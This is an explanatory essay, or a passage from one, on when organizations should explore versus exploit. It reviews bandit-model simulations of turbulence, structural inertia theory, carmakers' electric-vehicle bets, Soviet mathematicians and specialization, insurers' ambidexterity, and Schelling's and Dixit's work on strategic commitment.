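March found that an organization's code, meaning its official beliefs, became most accurate when the organization learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt the code. Members who adopt the code at once can no longer correct it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed more of the improvement, but the fast learners got more of the benefit, so members had no personal reason to learn slowly.

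Staff turnover can also preserve disagreement. New recruits in the model know less than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already. A moderate rate of turnover made the code more accurate when members learned quickly, but turnover only made it less accurate when they learned slowly, because there was already plenty of disagreement.

March then gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody was left to correct the code when the world changed. When newcomers replaced a tenth of the members each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

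This result shows that an organization can agree too much to survive in a changing world. It does not show that faster change calls for more exploration, because March reported the comparison at only one rate of change. Exploration also carries an unusually small penalty in this model, because March measured how much the organization knew, and nobody lost income by holding an unusual opinion.

### A slot machine with ten arms

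In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) tested many rates of change with a model in which exploration does cost income. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Trying a doubtful arm therefore uses up a pull that could have gone to the arm that looks best.

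Their bandit has ten arms, which stand for policies an organization could follow. The simulation draws each arm's chance of success from a Beta(2,2) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A success earns 1 and a failure loses 1. The organization initially believes that every arm succeeds half the time, then bases its belief about each arm on the average of all its results with that arm.

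It chooses among the arms by a softmax rule. If qᵢ is its belief about arm i, it picks that arm with probability

exp(10qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(10qⱼ/τ),

where τ sets how much it explores. Suppose it believes that three arms succeed 70, 80 and 70 percent of the time. It picks the 80 percent arm 96 percent of the time with τ at 0.25, 79 percent of the time with τ at 0.5, and 58 percent of the time with τ at 1. As τ approaches zero it always picks its favourite, and with a very large τ it picks at random.

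Posen and Levinthal ran 25,000 simulated organizations for 500 periods each, divided equally among five values of τ from nearly 0 to 1. In a stable world, the organizations with τ at 0.5 did best. They succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for someone who knew the best arm from the start. Organizations that never explored were choosing the best arm only 39 percent of the time by the end. Those with τ at 1 learned the most about the arms but kept switching away from the good ones, about every second period.

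The next simulations added turbulence, the probability that a shock hits in a given period. When a shock hits, each arm has a 50 percent chance of getting a new success probability, drawn from the same distribution as before. An arm therefore keeps the same success probability for 100 periods on average at a turbulence of 2 percent, but for only about 6 at 32 percent, the highest level tested.

Posen and Levinthal fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the best τ in a stable world was 0.56. The best value rose at very low levels of turbulence and then fell over most of the range. They regard this as consistent with March, who had tested only a fairly low rate of change. However, the rates in the two studies aren't quite comparable. Each of March's facts lasted 50 periods on average, the same as an arm at 4 percent turbulence.

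### Why exploration becomes less worthwhile

To find out why the best τ falls, Posen and Levinthal measured how closely an organization's beliefs matched the true chances of success. They froze some organizations' beliefs at period 400 and checked them again at period 500 to measure how much knowledge was lost to change. They compared these with organizations that kept learning to measure how much new knowledge came from exploration.

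As turbulence rose from zero to 1 percent, existing knowledge went out of date faster, so an organization gave up less by trying something else and gained more from continued learning. Beyond about 2 percent, the benefit from learning levelled off and then declined, because shocks kept making new discoveries out of date. Organizations also had less knowledge left to lose. At 8 percent turbulence, their knowledge score was 0.44, compared with 0.59 in a stable world, on a scale where random beliefs score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

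Posen and Levinthal cite a related 1999 result by Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady. In Keller and Rady's model, a monopolist doesn't know which of two demand curves it currently faces, and may experiment less with its price when demand switches between them more often.

Turbulence also makes organizations switch arms more often even when τ stays the same, which Posen and Levinthal call an action bias. After a shock, a favourite arm tends to do worse than expected, while neglected arms may have improved, so the organization's beliefs about the arms move closer together. The variance of these beliefs was nearly a third lower at 8 percent turbulence than in a stable world.

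The softmax rule is very sensitive to such changes. Suppose an organization with τ at 0.5 chooses between two arms that it believes succeed 80 and 60 percent of the time. It picks the worse arm about 2 percent of the time. If its belief about the better arm drops to 70 percent, it picks the worse arm 12 percent of the time.

Part of the fall in the best τ may offset the extra switching that turbulence causes, so the fall does not prove that organizations should switch less often in a turbulent world. A firm that abandons its policies more often than before may be doing so because of this bias rather than a new strategy.

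In these simulations, shocks reshuffle the arms but leave their average quality unchanged. Posen and Levinthal also tried shocks that made the arms better or worse on average, with turbulence fixed at 5 percent. The best τ was higher when shocks improved the arms. An organization sees its favourite arm doing well but rarely tries the others, so it doesn't realize that they have improved too. It then chooses the favourite too often and needs a higher τ to compensate. When shocks made the arms worse, the favourite became less attractive, the action bias grew stronger and the best τ fell.

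Flash memory is their example of a change for the better. It reduced the profits from making spinning hard drives but created opportunities in music players, phones and cars that more than made up for the loss. By this reasoning, a firm should explore more after a change like that than after one that only moves profits around.

### GM and Ford after 2007

Posen and Levinthal use the American car industry to illustrate the danger of exploring too much. After 2007, oil prices rose sharply, the housing market collapsed and buyers turned to smaller cars. GM invested in the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid, and cut spending on mid-size, fuel-efficient cars. By the time the Volt went on sale in 2010, oil had become cheaper and many buyers were short of money. Ford concentrated on refining what it already had. It developed more efficient petrol engines, put hybrid systems in important models and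 adapted its successful European Fiesta for American buyers. It also kept a smaller electric programme.

The case was weak evidence even at the time. GM went bankrupt in 2009 and Ford didn't, so comparing the two companies' results reveals little about the Volt. Posen and Levinthal also conceded that GM's investment might become worthwhile if fuel prices later rose.

Later results don't clearly favour either company. Ford went on to bet on electric cars on a much larger scale and wrote off roughly $20 billion, more than GM did. GM took a $6 billion charge for cutting its production of electric cars and batteries, according to *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft*, an article in the German trade journal Autohaus.

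*西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes such losses mainly to assets that had lost value, cancelled projects, compensation for suppliers and restructuring. Carmakers had built whole factories and model ranges on the assumption that demand would keep growing. The losses therefore came mostly from failed commitments rather than from exploration, and a firm that had tried out electric cars on a small scale would have lost far less.

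Neither company has given up on electric cars. GM has brought back the Chevrolet Bolt, a cheaper electric model it had discontinued. Ford stopped making its large electric pickup, the F-150 Lightning, but still plans to deliver the midsize electric pickup based on its new platform. It plans to start deliveries of the truck, now named the Fathom, in autumn 2027, at just under $30,000 including delivery. In Posen and Levinthal's bandit model, pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, but experience with one electric car helps a firm design the next. The model may therefore undervalue the kind of exploration carmakers do.

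### Forgetting stale evidence

The simulated organizations are also slow to notice change, because they never discard old results. Suppose an arm has succeeded 70 times in 100 tries when a shock cuts its chance of success to 30 percent. Its average will take about another 100 tries to fall to 50 percent. LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, argue that this makes Posen and Levinthal's organizations implausibly bad at learning, and that 500 periods is too short to show how a strategy performs in the long run.

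They tested two ways of forgetting. In the simpler one, an organization with at least 30 results for its current arm compares the success rates of the older and newer halves, then deletes the older half with a probability equal to the difference. If the arm succeeded 70 percent of the time in the older half and 40 percent in the newer half, the chance of deletion is 30 percent. The organization forgets more often when its results change, so it doesn't need to know how turbulent the world is.

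In the fuller version, whenever the organization deletes old results, it also resets its belief to 50 percent for every arm it hasn't tried since the last deletion. This gives an arm that failed long ago another chance.

With τ at 0.5 and no forgetting, the average payoff over 5,000 periods fell from 0.61 in a stable world to about 0.2 at a turbulence of only 0.5 percent. At 32 percent it was close to zero, no better than choosing at random. Both kinds of forgetting gave much higher payoffs at every level of turbulence, and the fuller version did best in the long run.

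Over 5,000 periods, the best τ fell steadily as turbulence rose from 0.5 to 32 percent, with or without forgetting. Over 500 periods, it fell overall with the fuller version and stayed fairly flat with the simpler one. LiCalzi and Marchiori conclude that the rise and fall in the original results is an artefact of including the case with no turbulence. But that case is a real possibility, and in the long run the best τ was lower there than at 0.5 percent turbulence. Some exploration that would be wasteful in a permanently stable world is worthwhile when shocks are rare, as in the shop example.

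Their results therefore strengthen the case against exploring more as change becomes more frequent, but they don't support keeping old beliefs. The fuller version did well by retaining fairly little knowledge and updating its beliefs quickly. With τ held fixed, it also switched arms more often as turbulence rose.

### Slow to change its mind, quick to act

*Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025) separates how fast an organization changes its beliefs from how much it explores. After each result, the organization moves its belief about an arm's chance of success a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 after a success or toward 0 after a failure. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about seven tries, rather than 100, to lower its belief from 70 to 50 percent after the true chance falls to 30 percent.

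They simulated 10,000 different environments with 100 arms and 100 periods, then repeated the simulation with 10 arms. The table shows how much less different organizations earned in a stable world than they would have by always choosing the best arm. "Exploratory" corresponds to a τ of 1 on Posen and Levinthal's scale.

| Learning rate | How it chooses | Shortfall with 100 arms | Shortfall with 10 arms |
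|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (0.1) | Always its favourite | 21% | 11% |
| Slow (0.1) | Exploratory | 44% | 21% |
| Very fast (1.0) | Either way | about 32% | up to 26% |

The slow learner that always chose its favourite usually tried only seven or eight of the 100 arms. The best of these was typically better than about 90 percent of all the arms, while more exploratory organizations often found one close to the best. But the slow learner almost always stayed with a good arm once it found one. The slow, exploratory organization tried about 60 arms, and after choosing one of the ten best, it chose the same arm again in the next period only about 5 percent of the time.

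An organization that always picks its favourite option can still discover alternatives if it starts by assuming that untried options are average. When repeated failures lower its estimate of the favourite below that level, it tries something new. Levinthal and Schliesmann call this combination of slow learning and decisive choice "cautious exploitation". An organization that started out pessimistic about everything it hadn't tried could easily get stuck.

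They then added Posen and Levinthal's turbulence to the version with 10 arms. The best τ stayed close to zero at every level of turbulence, while the best learning rate rose as turbulence increased. At 32 percent turbulence, the best learning rate was 0.3, but its shortfall of about 30 percent was only slightly smaller than the 31 percent at a rate of 0.1. So an organization in a changing world should give somewhat more weight to recent results, but it doesn't need to try arms it believes are worse.

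This also helps explain why Posen and Levinthal found that moderate exploration was best. When beliefs are averages of all past results, the hundredth result with an arm changes the belief far less than the first. The organization's beliefs soon become almost fixed, so it has to explore deliberately to compensate. When Levinthal and Schliesmann used averages with 10 arms in a stable world, moderate exploration became best again. Even then, its shortfall was about 12 percent, slightly worse than that of cautious exploitation.

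Cautious exploitation suits problems where good policies sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed. It helps less when a single try reveals an arm's true value. In a version of the model without random variation, Levinthal and Schliesmann found that moderate exploration and fast learning were best. They compare this to Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, where each material either gave enough light or didn't. A firm with many possible designs and a quick, reliable test should therefore explore more than a firm that has to judge a new business model from a few months of sales.

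### Looking for knowledge that lasts

Exploration in these models is crude because the organization ignores how long a discovery will remain useful. Suppose a café could find out either which cake is fashionable, worth 10 a week for about 4 weeks, or which opening hours suit the neighbourhood, worth 2 a week for about 100 weeks. The cake brings in more at first, but the opening hours are worth about 200 in total and the cake only about 40.

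Computer scientists have built this idea into algorithms for bandit problems. A popular method called Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that the method can do badly when conditions change, because it doesn't account for how quickly different kinds of information become useless. Their alternative gives low priority to information that won't last, and it beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

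Most other methods for changing environments rely less on old data, for example by discarding it or giving it less weight. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) points out that these methods often have no good way to seek out information that will stay useful. Frequent change is therefore a reason both to explore less and to be more selective about what to explore.

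When discoveries last and lead to further discoveries, giving up exploration can be disastrous. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a simulated economy in which 20 workers either use known technologies, copy better ones or search for new ones. Workers produce nothing while searching, but the technologies they find never become obsolete, and those further from the starting point tend to be more productive.

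Growth was fastest when about 10 percent of the workers using a technology left to search in each period. The researchers tried only eleven rates between 0 and 100 percent, so the best rate could be somewhat higher or lower. When workers stopped searching after 50 periods, growth soon ended, and by period 201 typical output was less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was with continued search. We can infer little about real economies from the size of this gap, but it shows how much the case against exploration depends on discoveries becoming obsolete.

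### When switching is costly or impossible

Posen and Levinthal agree with LiCalzi and Marchiori that the choice of τ matters less when turbulence is high. If shocks wipe out almost everything an organization learns, cautious and adventurous organizations end up with similar results. The finding that a low τ is best at high turbulence therefore matters little in practice when switching is free, as it is in all these bandit simulations.

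A modest switching cost makes exploration less attractive. In LiCalzi and Marchiori's replication of the stable case, organizations with τ at 0.5 earned 0.56 per period and by the end were switching arms in 18 percent of periods. With τ at 0.25, they earned 0.52 and were switching in only 2 percent. If those switching rates held throughout, the lower τ would be better whenever a switch cost more than 0.25, a quarter of what one success earns. Posen and Levinthal likewise note that if exploring has a direct cost, exploring too little is safer than exploring too much at high turbulence.

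The simulations also reward average performance, which isn't always what matters. In a second model in the 1991 article, March considered organizations competing to be the best in a group. Only average performance affected the chance of beating a single rival, but variability mattered more as the number of rivals grew, because the winner was likely to have done exceptionally well. A drug company hoping to be first with a treatment might therefore sensibly try an approach that does worse on average but has a better chance of spectacular success.

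Exploiting the best arm also differs from committing to it irreversibly. An organization with τ near zero drops its favourite as soon as another arm looks better. It can still choose any arm, but it does little to test the alternatives.

An organization that could never leave its first choice would do badly in Posen and Levinthal's model. Suppose it happened to start on the best of the ten arms, which earns about 0.66 per period on average. At a turbulence of 2 percent, the arm would last about 100 periods before a shock redrew it, and earn about 66 in that time. After that, the expected payoff would be zero per period, because a redrawn arm succeeds half the time on average. Over 5,000 periods, the organization would earn only about 0.013 per period. Being locked in has no benefit in the model, since an arm doesn't become more productive with use and there are no rivals to deter.

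## Which kinds of change favour inertia: models and field evidence

In the bandit simulations, turbulence mostly means how often conditions change. Real changes also differ in size and in whether each one continues or reverses the last. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker, 2016) separates the frequency, magnitude and direction of change in another bandit model. Inertia is an organization's tendency to keep its present course when conditions change, and the model represents it as a low level of exploration.

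Frequent changes of direction made exploration less valuable and gave inert organizations a decisive advantage. Greater variance in the environment, persistent trends, and rare, large shocks favoured exploration.

A small example shows why the direction of change matters. Suppose a shop sells an old product and could switch to a newer one at a cost of 30. Both earn the same at first, and the newer product's advantage then changes in one of four ways over the next ten months.

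| The newer product's monthly advantage | Extra income over ten months | Worth a switching cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2 every month | 110 | Yes |
| Rises by 2 one month and falls back the next | 10 | No |
| Rises by 8 one month and falls back the next | 40 | Yes |
| Jumps by 20 at the start and stays there | 200 | Yes |

The changes in the top two rows are equally large and frequent. If they all go the same way, they add up and the shop should switch, but if they alternate, each gain disappears before the shop has earned much from it.

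Exploration is probably more valuable when payoffs vary widely, because a firm can keep its good discoveries and drop the bad ones. If ten untried products each earn somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely, the best of them earns about 58 on average, which is 8 more than a product picked at random. If they earn between 0 and 100, the best earns about 91, or 41 more. The best product still has to stay good for long enough to cover the cost of the search.

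For markets where opportunities come and go quickly, Stieglitz and colleagues advise managers to find actions that pay well on average across conditions and stay with them. A seaside café that switches between ice cream and soup may keep guessing the weather wrong, but it could instead concentrate on coffee, which sells reasonably well on any day. Concentrating on coffee makes the café inert but not very specialized. In the first worked example, the general plan resembles coffee more than the specialized plan does. A result that favours inertia therefore doesn't necessarily favour specialization.

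Stieglitz and colleagues also found that in changing environments, the best performers were generally more inert than less successful organizations. A manager who sees this pattern among real firms can't conclude that stability caused their success, because a firm that happens to find a good policy early has little reason to change it, while an unlucky one keeps looking.

Parker and van Witteloostuijn's *Reorganizational Proliferation* reviews simulations in which adapting makes a firm's short-run results erratic, so competition doesn't always eliminate the firms with the worst long-run prospects. An inert firm may outlive an adapting one only because the adapting firm ran out of money partway through the change.

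### Why reorganizing is dangerous

Michael Hannan and John Freeman made a different case for inertia in a 1984 article. They argued that people prefer to deal with organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. A hospital, for example, must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. To be reliable and accountable, an organization needs a structure that stays much the same from day to day, which it gets by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines.

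Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the argument as a chain of causes. Formal goals and standard routines make an organization's structure easy to reproduce, which makes the organization inert. Inertia also grows with age and size. Inert organizations are less likely to try to change their core features, and since such attempts raise the risk of failure, organizations that avoid them tend to survive.

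In Hannan and Freeman's theory, a firm may know exactly which structure would suit its market and still be safer with the old one, because the transition itself is dangerous. In Posen and Levinthal's bandit model, switching carries no penalty, and exploration loses its value because new knowledge soon becomes outdated. Hannan and Freeman's argument can therefore hold even for a change whose benefits would last, if the organization is unlikely to survive long enough to enjoy them.

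Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) developed the argument into formal theorems in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*. The more a change disrupts an organization's architecture and culture, the longer it takes and the more opportunities the organization misses in the meantime. More significant changes therefore cause a larger increase in the organization's risk of death, and that risk keeps growing as long as the reorganization continues.

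Whether reorganizing helps a firm survive can depend on how long it takes. Suppose a firm's chance of closing each year is 5 percent with an outdated structure, 2 percent with a suitable one, and 10 percent while it reorganizes. If it keeps the outdated structure, it has a 60 percent chance of still being open after ten years. Reorganizing raises that chance to 69 percent if it takes two years, but lowers it to 58 percent if it takes four.

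Even with the two-year reorganization, it takes about five and a half years from the start before the reorganized firm is more likely to still be open than one that kept its old structure. If conditions usually change again sooner than that and make the new structure outdated too, the firm does better to keep the old one. For a four-year reorganization, the break-even point is about eleven years. The example keeps the yearly risk during reorganization constant. If the risk rises with time, as Hannan and colleagues argue, long reorganizations are an even worse choice.

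One reorganization can also make others necessary. A company that merges two departments may then have to change its pay scales, software and reporting lines. If each reorganization has a probability r of requiring another, a single decision to reorganize leads to 1 / (1 − r) reorganizations on average, which is two if r is 50 percent and five if r is 80 percent.

In Parker and van Witteloostuijn's model, managers choose how much to reorganize by weighing the immediate cost against the benefit of a better fit, but they ignore these later effects. Parker and van Witteloostuijn suggest this is partly because many chief executives leave before a reorganization is complete. The result can range from complete stasis to chaos, depending on how strongly managers push for change and how strongly the organization resists it.

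Parker and van Witteloostuijn treat the push for change and the resistance to it as separate forces rather than opposite ends of one scale. A company can have a lot of both, with executives who reorganize constantly and a workforce that carries on much as before. Such a company pays for change but gets the benefits of neither flexibility nor stability.

The most inert organization does not necessarily do best. Parker and van Witteloostuijn cite a simulation by Larsen and Lomi in which the best level of inertia was limited but above the lowest attainable. They also cite Ethiraj and Levinthal, who simulated managers redesigning complex organizations to restore their fit with the environment. Redesign still helped at moderate rates of environmental change but became less effective as change sped up or the organization grew.

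The theory is hard to test on real firms because those that reorganize are often already in trouble. A high failure rate among them doesn't prove that reorganizing caused the failures, just as a high death rate among surgical patients doesn't prove that surgery is harmful. A convincing test would need firms that had to reorganize for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Trapped by success or by failure

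In a 1993 article, Daniel Levinthal and James March described two ways that learning can go wrong. In one, the success trap, a firm gets good at one activity, which then pays better than anything new. So the firm does more of it and gets better still, until it can hardly do anything else. Such a firm resembles the skilled veteran in the learning model who never moved to the better technology.

In the failure trap, a firm tries something new, gets poor results and moves on to another idea before the first has had time to work. Suppose an established method earns 10 a year, while any new method earns 4 in its first year, 8 in its second and 12 a year after that. A firm that drops every new method after one disappointing year earns 4 a year indefinitely. If it had stayed with the first new method, its total earnings would have matched those from the established method by the end of the sixth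 year and exceeded them from then on.

The success trap is the main objection to the case for inertia, because a firm caught in it has good results until its market disappears. That firm needs to search more, whereas a firm in the failure trap needs to commit for longer. You can't tell which trap a firm is in from how fast its industry changes. In the example, though, a new method has to remain useful for more than six years to make up for its early losses, which is less likely when change is frequent.

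### How flexible routines can hide what works

Flexibility can also make it harder for an organization to learn which of its practices are good. Levinthal and Marino's (2013) *Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation* simulates organizations that each have a collection of practices. Every practice has a stable template, such as a written procedure, and a version that people carry out. The template is a string of yes-or-no elements, and plasticity is the probability that people can adapt any given element.

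People start from the template and change one adaptable element at a time. With some probability they test the change and keep it only if it improves results; otherwise they keep it without checking. From time to time, the organization chooses among its practices by their results, but it can pass on only the templates, not what people have learned to do with them.

Plasticity was more useful when the environment changed more. But when the organization selected strongly among its practices, it generally did better with less plasticity, because adaptation had blurred the differences between good and bad templates.

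Suppose a restaurant chain has two recipes for the same dish. Customers rate one 60 and the other 75 when cooks follow them exactly. If the cooks can improvise, they may bring both up to 80, and head office can no longer tell which recipe to send to new branches. If it sends the wrong one, each new branch starts at 60 and its cooks have to work out the improvements again. Cooks who followed the recipes exactly would have served worse meals at first, but head office would have seen which recipe was better.

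Levinthal and Marino found an exception, in which more plasticity can raise the organization's overall performance if people almost always keep only the changes that improve results. The value of giving people discretion therefore depends heavily on how well they can judge their own changes. An organization can also reduce the problem by rewriting the procedure when someone improves on it. At the NUMMI car plant, workers helped redesign standardized jobs, which made good changes easier to see and copy than if workers had improvised privately.

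### Disruption in uniform and diverse industries

Variety can also exist between firms instead of within them. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated industries of 100 firms over 400 rounds. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff from one decision can depend on others. A firm first tries to improve by changing a single decision, and it looks to other firms only if no such change helps.

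In the main version, firms can choose from a shared set of practices that recur among the leading firms, such as just-in-time production. A firm compares how well several would work in its own case before adopting one. At round 200, a disruption redraws the payoffs of some or all of the decisions.

The disruption makes the shared practices less useful, but it also lets firms that had run out of improvements find new ones. When all the payoffs changed, 98 to 100 percent of stuck firms could again improve by changing one decision. Almirall and Tucci measured each industry by the best strategy any of its firms had found. On average, disruption raised this measure in uniform industries, which had little useful shared knowledge to lose, and lowered it in diverse ones. The benefit to uniform industries weakened, and sometimes vanished, when firms could change very few decisions.

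Diverse industries still finished ahead of uniform ones at every level of disruption. A complete disruption removed about half of their advantage, but even then they ended up with a better strategy than a uniform industry that had not been disrupted. The positive effect of disruption on uniform industries therefore does not show that uniformity is good preparation for change.

An industry can be diverse even if every firm in it is narrow, as long as the firms are narrow in different ways. A government or an investor with shares in many firms can benefit from this variety without asking any single firm to hedge, but the owner of one firm can't, because another firm may have the best strategy. The simulation also has only one disruption, so it is more relevant to large, rare shocks than to frequent reversals.

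Copying can make an industry more uniform and keep outdated practices in use. In the later part of the simulation, copying the best visible competitor reduced diversity more than twice as much as choosing from the shared collection did. After a complete disruption, fewer than one in twelve shared practices lost support, even though the differences in what they offered a given firm shrank by more than 40 percent. Almirall and Tucci therefore warn that a practice's popularity is a poor guide to its value after conditions change. A firm that stays with a common practice may think the choice is safe even though nobody has tested the practice since the disruption.

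### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Field evidence on specialization is rare because fast-moving fields usually attract different people from slow-moving ones. The collapse of Soviet control around 1989 made it possible to avoid this problem. Soviet mathematicians had been cut off from foreign colleagues, and the government had restricted travel and publication abroad. They were especially far ahead in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis. When the restrictions ended, decades of their work reached the rest of the world at once.

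Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organized sets become disorganized, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this influx to compare specialists and generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, leaving out Soviet authors and anyone with fewer than four papers before the collapse. A specialist was someone who had published in only one of 33 subfields. To measure breadth, they calculated

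1 − √(sum of squared shares of papers in each subfield),

which is 0 for a specialist and 0.29 for someone who divides their papers equally between two subfields. Generalists were people who scored above 0.29. Teodoridis and colleagues left out everyone in between, though they got similar results with a continuous measure.

The researchers measured each mathematician's output by counting papers, both unweighted and weighted by later citations. They then compared how output changed after 1989 for specialists and generalists, in the subfields most affected by Soviet work and in less affected ones. The table rescales their estimates so that the change for generalists in less affected subfields is 100.

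| Group | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists, less affected fields | 100 | 100 |
| Specialists, less affected fields | 92 | 78 |
| Generalists, most affected fields | 77 | 63 |
| Specialists, most affected fields | 97 | 90 |

On the citation-weighted measure, specialists fell behind generalists by 22 percent in less affected fields but gained about 43 percent on them in the most affected fields. Specialists in the most affected fields also gained on generalists in the number of papers among the most cited 5 percent.

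Teodoridis and colleagues attribute the difference to where new ideas come from. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations of what they already know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast field, new material keeps arriving, and people who know the field deeply can see sooner how to use it. Generalists fall behind there because they have to keep up with several fields at once.

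But much of the specialists' relative gain came from generalists doing worse. Compared with similar mathematicians in less affected fields, specialists' citation-weighted output was 16 percent higher and generalists' was 37 percent lower. Specialists published only 5 percent more papers, a difference that could easily be chance. Competition for collaborators may be part of the reason. Generalists in the most affected fields had 31 percent fewer collaborators than those elsewhere, while specialists had 18 percent more. So specialization helped individual mathematicians compete, but a field wouldn't necessarily have produced much more if all its members had specialized.

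The evidence that the influx caused these changes is fairly strong. Mathematicians elsewhere had no control over when it came, and specialists and generalists showed no sign of diverging in this way beforehand. The results also held among 4,076 people matched on earlier productivity. The same pattern appeared in Japan, where there is no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, which makes competition for jobs from Soviet emigrants a less likely explanation.

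The collapse didn't determine who became a specialist, though. Specialists may already have differed from generalists in ways that helped them absorb new work, such as knowing the people most likely to understand it. The study therefore shows how an influx of knowledge changed the gap between the two groups, but not how much a particular generalist would have gained by specializing years earlier.

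These specialist mathematicians did well by using new results quickly, whereas the inert organizations in Stieglitz and colleagues' model did well by ignoring short-lived changes. The mathematicians had concentrated their effort without being slow to respond. They also weren't committed in the way the owner of a steel plant is, since a mathematician can start reading about another subfield at any time.

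The effect of change also depends on whether new knowledge adds to existing expertise or replaces it. The Soviet results added to what specialists knew and left old theorems true. Teodoridis and colleagues caution that specialists might lose their advantage in a scientific revolution that undermines the foundations of their field. Expertise in a software tool loses value when a new tool replaces it, whereas a new theorem often makes it more useful to know the old ones. This difference may help explain why applied science and engineering graduates, as Deming and Noray found, lose much of their early wage advantage in jobs that change quickly. For someone choosing what to study, whether new knowledge will build on existing skills may therefore matter more than how fast it arrives.

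### Insurers that kept the same balance

Many management researchers favour a middle course in which a firm both explores and exploits, an approach they call ambidexterity. A 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues is among the evidence that ambidexterity improves performance. In most of this work, however, researchers take a fairly static view and say little about whether a firm should keep the same balance for years.

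In *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018) studied that question with data on insurers worldwide from 1999 to 2014. They treated the years up to 2005, which included the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, as a period of sudden change, and the years from 2006 as a period of more gradual change.

Firms that had reached a balance tended to keep it, especially if they had resources to spare. So a firm can get stuck in the middle as well as at either extreme. One reason is that managers who have spent years building an ambidextrous firm defend it against short-term pressure to change. Another is that the elaborate structures it needs give people and departments a stake in keeping it. Managers may also dislike closing off a line of work, like the players in Shin and Ariely's game who kept returning to save doors that weren't worth saving.

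Keeping a steady balance between exploration and exploitation improved firms' long-term financial performance in the period of gradual change, probably because they got better at managing both with practice. It hurt performance in the period of sudden change, because the balance no longer suited the conditions and firms were slow to alter it. This fits Stieglitz and colleagues' finding that large, rare shocks reward flexibility, but the inert firms here were the ones that kept exploring and exploiting in the same proportions. A firm can keep many options open and still be inert if it never reconsiders how much to spend on them. For some insurers, adapting to a shock might have meant pausing experiments to concentrate on one urgent problem.

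The insurers chose their own balance, so this is weaker causal evidence than the study of mathematicians. Well-run firms may have been better both at keeping a steady balance and at making money when conditions were calm. The comparison also covers only one industry in two periods, which differed in many ways besides the type of change. The supposedly gradual period includes the financial crisis of 2008, when the American government rescued the insurer AIG. If that counts as a sudden change for insurers, the results give less support to the idea that a steady balance helps only in calm conditions.

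## Commitment that changes what rivals do

In the examples so far, conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the firm's choices. But rivals watch each other and adjust. A firm can therefore gain by giving up a valuable option if its rivals behave differently once they know the option is gone.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain power by becoming unable to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows this won't believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. The buyer can make the refusal credible through a binding bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept.

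The bet only takes options away from the buyer, and it works because the seller knows about it. If the seller didn't know, the buyer would have made what Schelling calls a "needless surrender of flexibility". The bet also has to be hard to undo, or the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

Timing also matters. If the seller has already made a binding promise not to accept less than $19,000, the buyer's bet only prevents the sale. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and whose offers become binding when signed. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they can't trade even though many prices would suit them both.

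Schelling's real examples include union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks to prevent themselves from settling for less, and governments that negotiate under laws they can't quickly change. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such negotiators have limited their own options on purpose.

### Capacity as a deterrent

A firm can bind itself by building a factory. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979), a working paper published in 1980, models this. An established firm builds capacity, and a possible entrant sees it and decides whether to enter. If it does, both firms choose how much to produce. Because the established firm has already paid for its capacity, using it costs little, so the firm will produce more after entry than if it still had to buy the capacity.

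Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, each unit of output needs a unit of capacity costing 30, and there are no other running costs. The entrant must also pay 450 to set up.

| Capacity the established firm builds | Entrant's profit if it enters | Result | Established firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 450 | Entry | 900 |
| 45 | 56 | Entry | 1,013 |
| 48 | −9 | No entry | 2,016 |

A firm with no possible rivals would build 45 units of capacity and earn 2,025. The 3 extra units built here reduce profit by only 9 and prevent an entrant from cutting it by about half.

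Deterrence depends on the same conditions as the buyer's bet. If the entrant can't see the capacity, building more won't influence its decision. If the entrant has already paid to set up, the capacity comes too late to keep it out. If the established firm could resell unused capacity for what it cost, it would respond to entry by selling 18 of its 48 units of capacity and producing 30 units, and the entrant would earn a profit of 450. In this example, deterrence fails if the firm can resell capacity for more than about 12 percent of its original cost.

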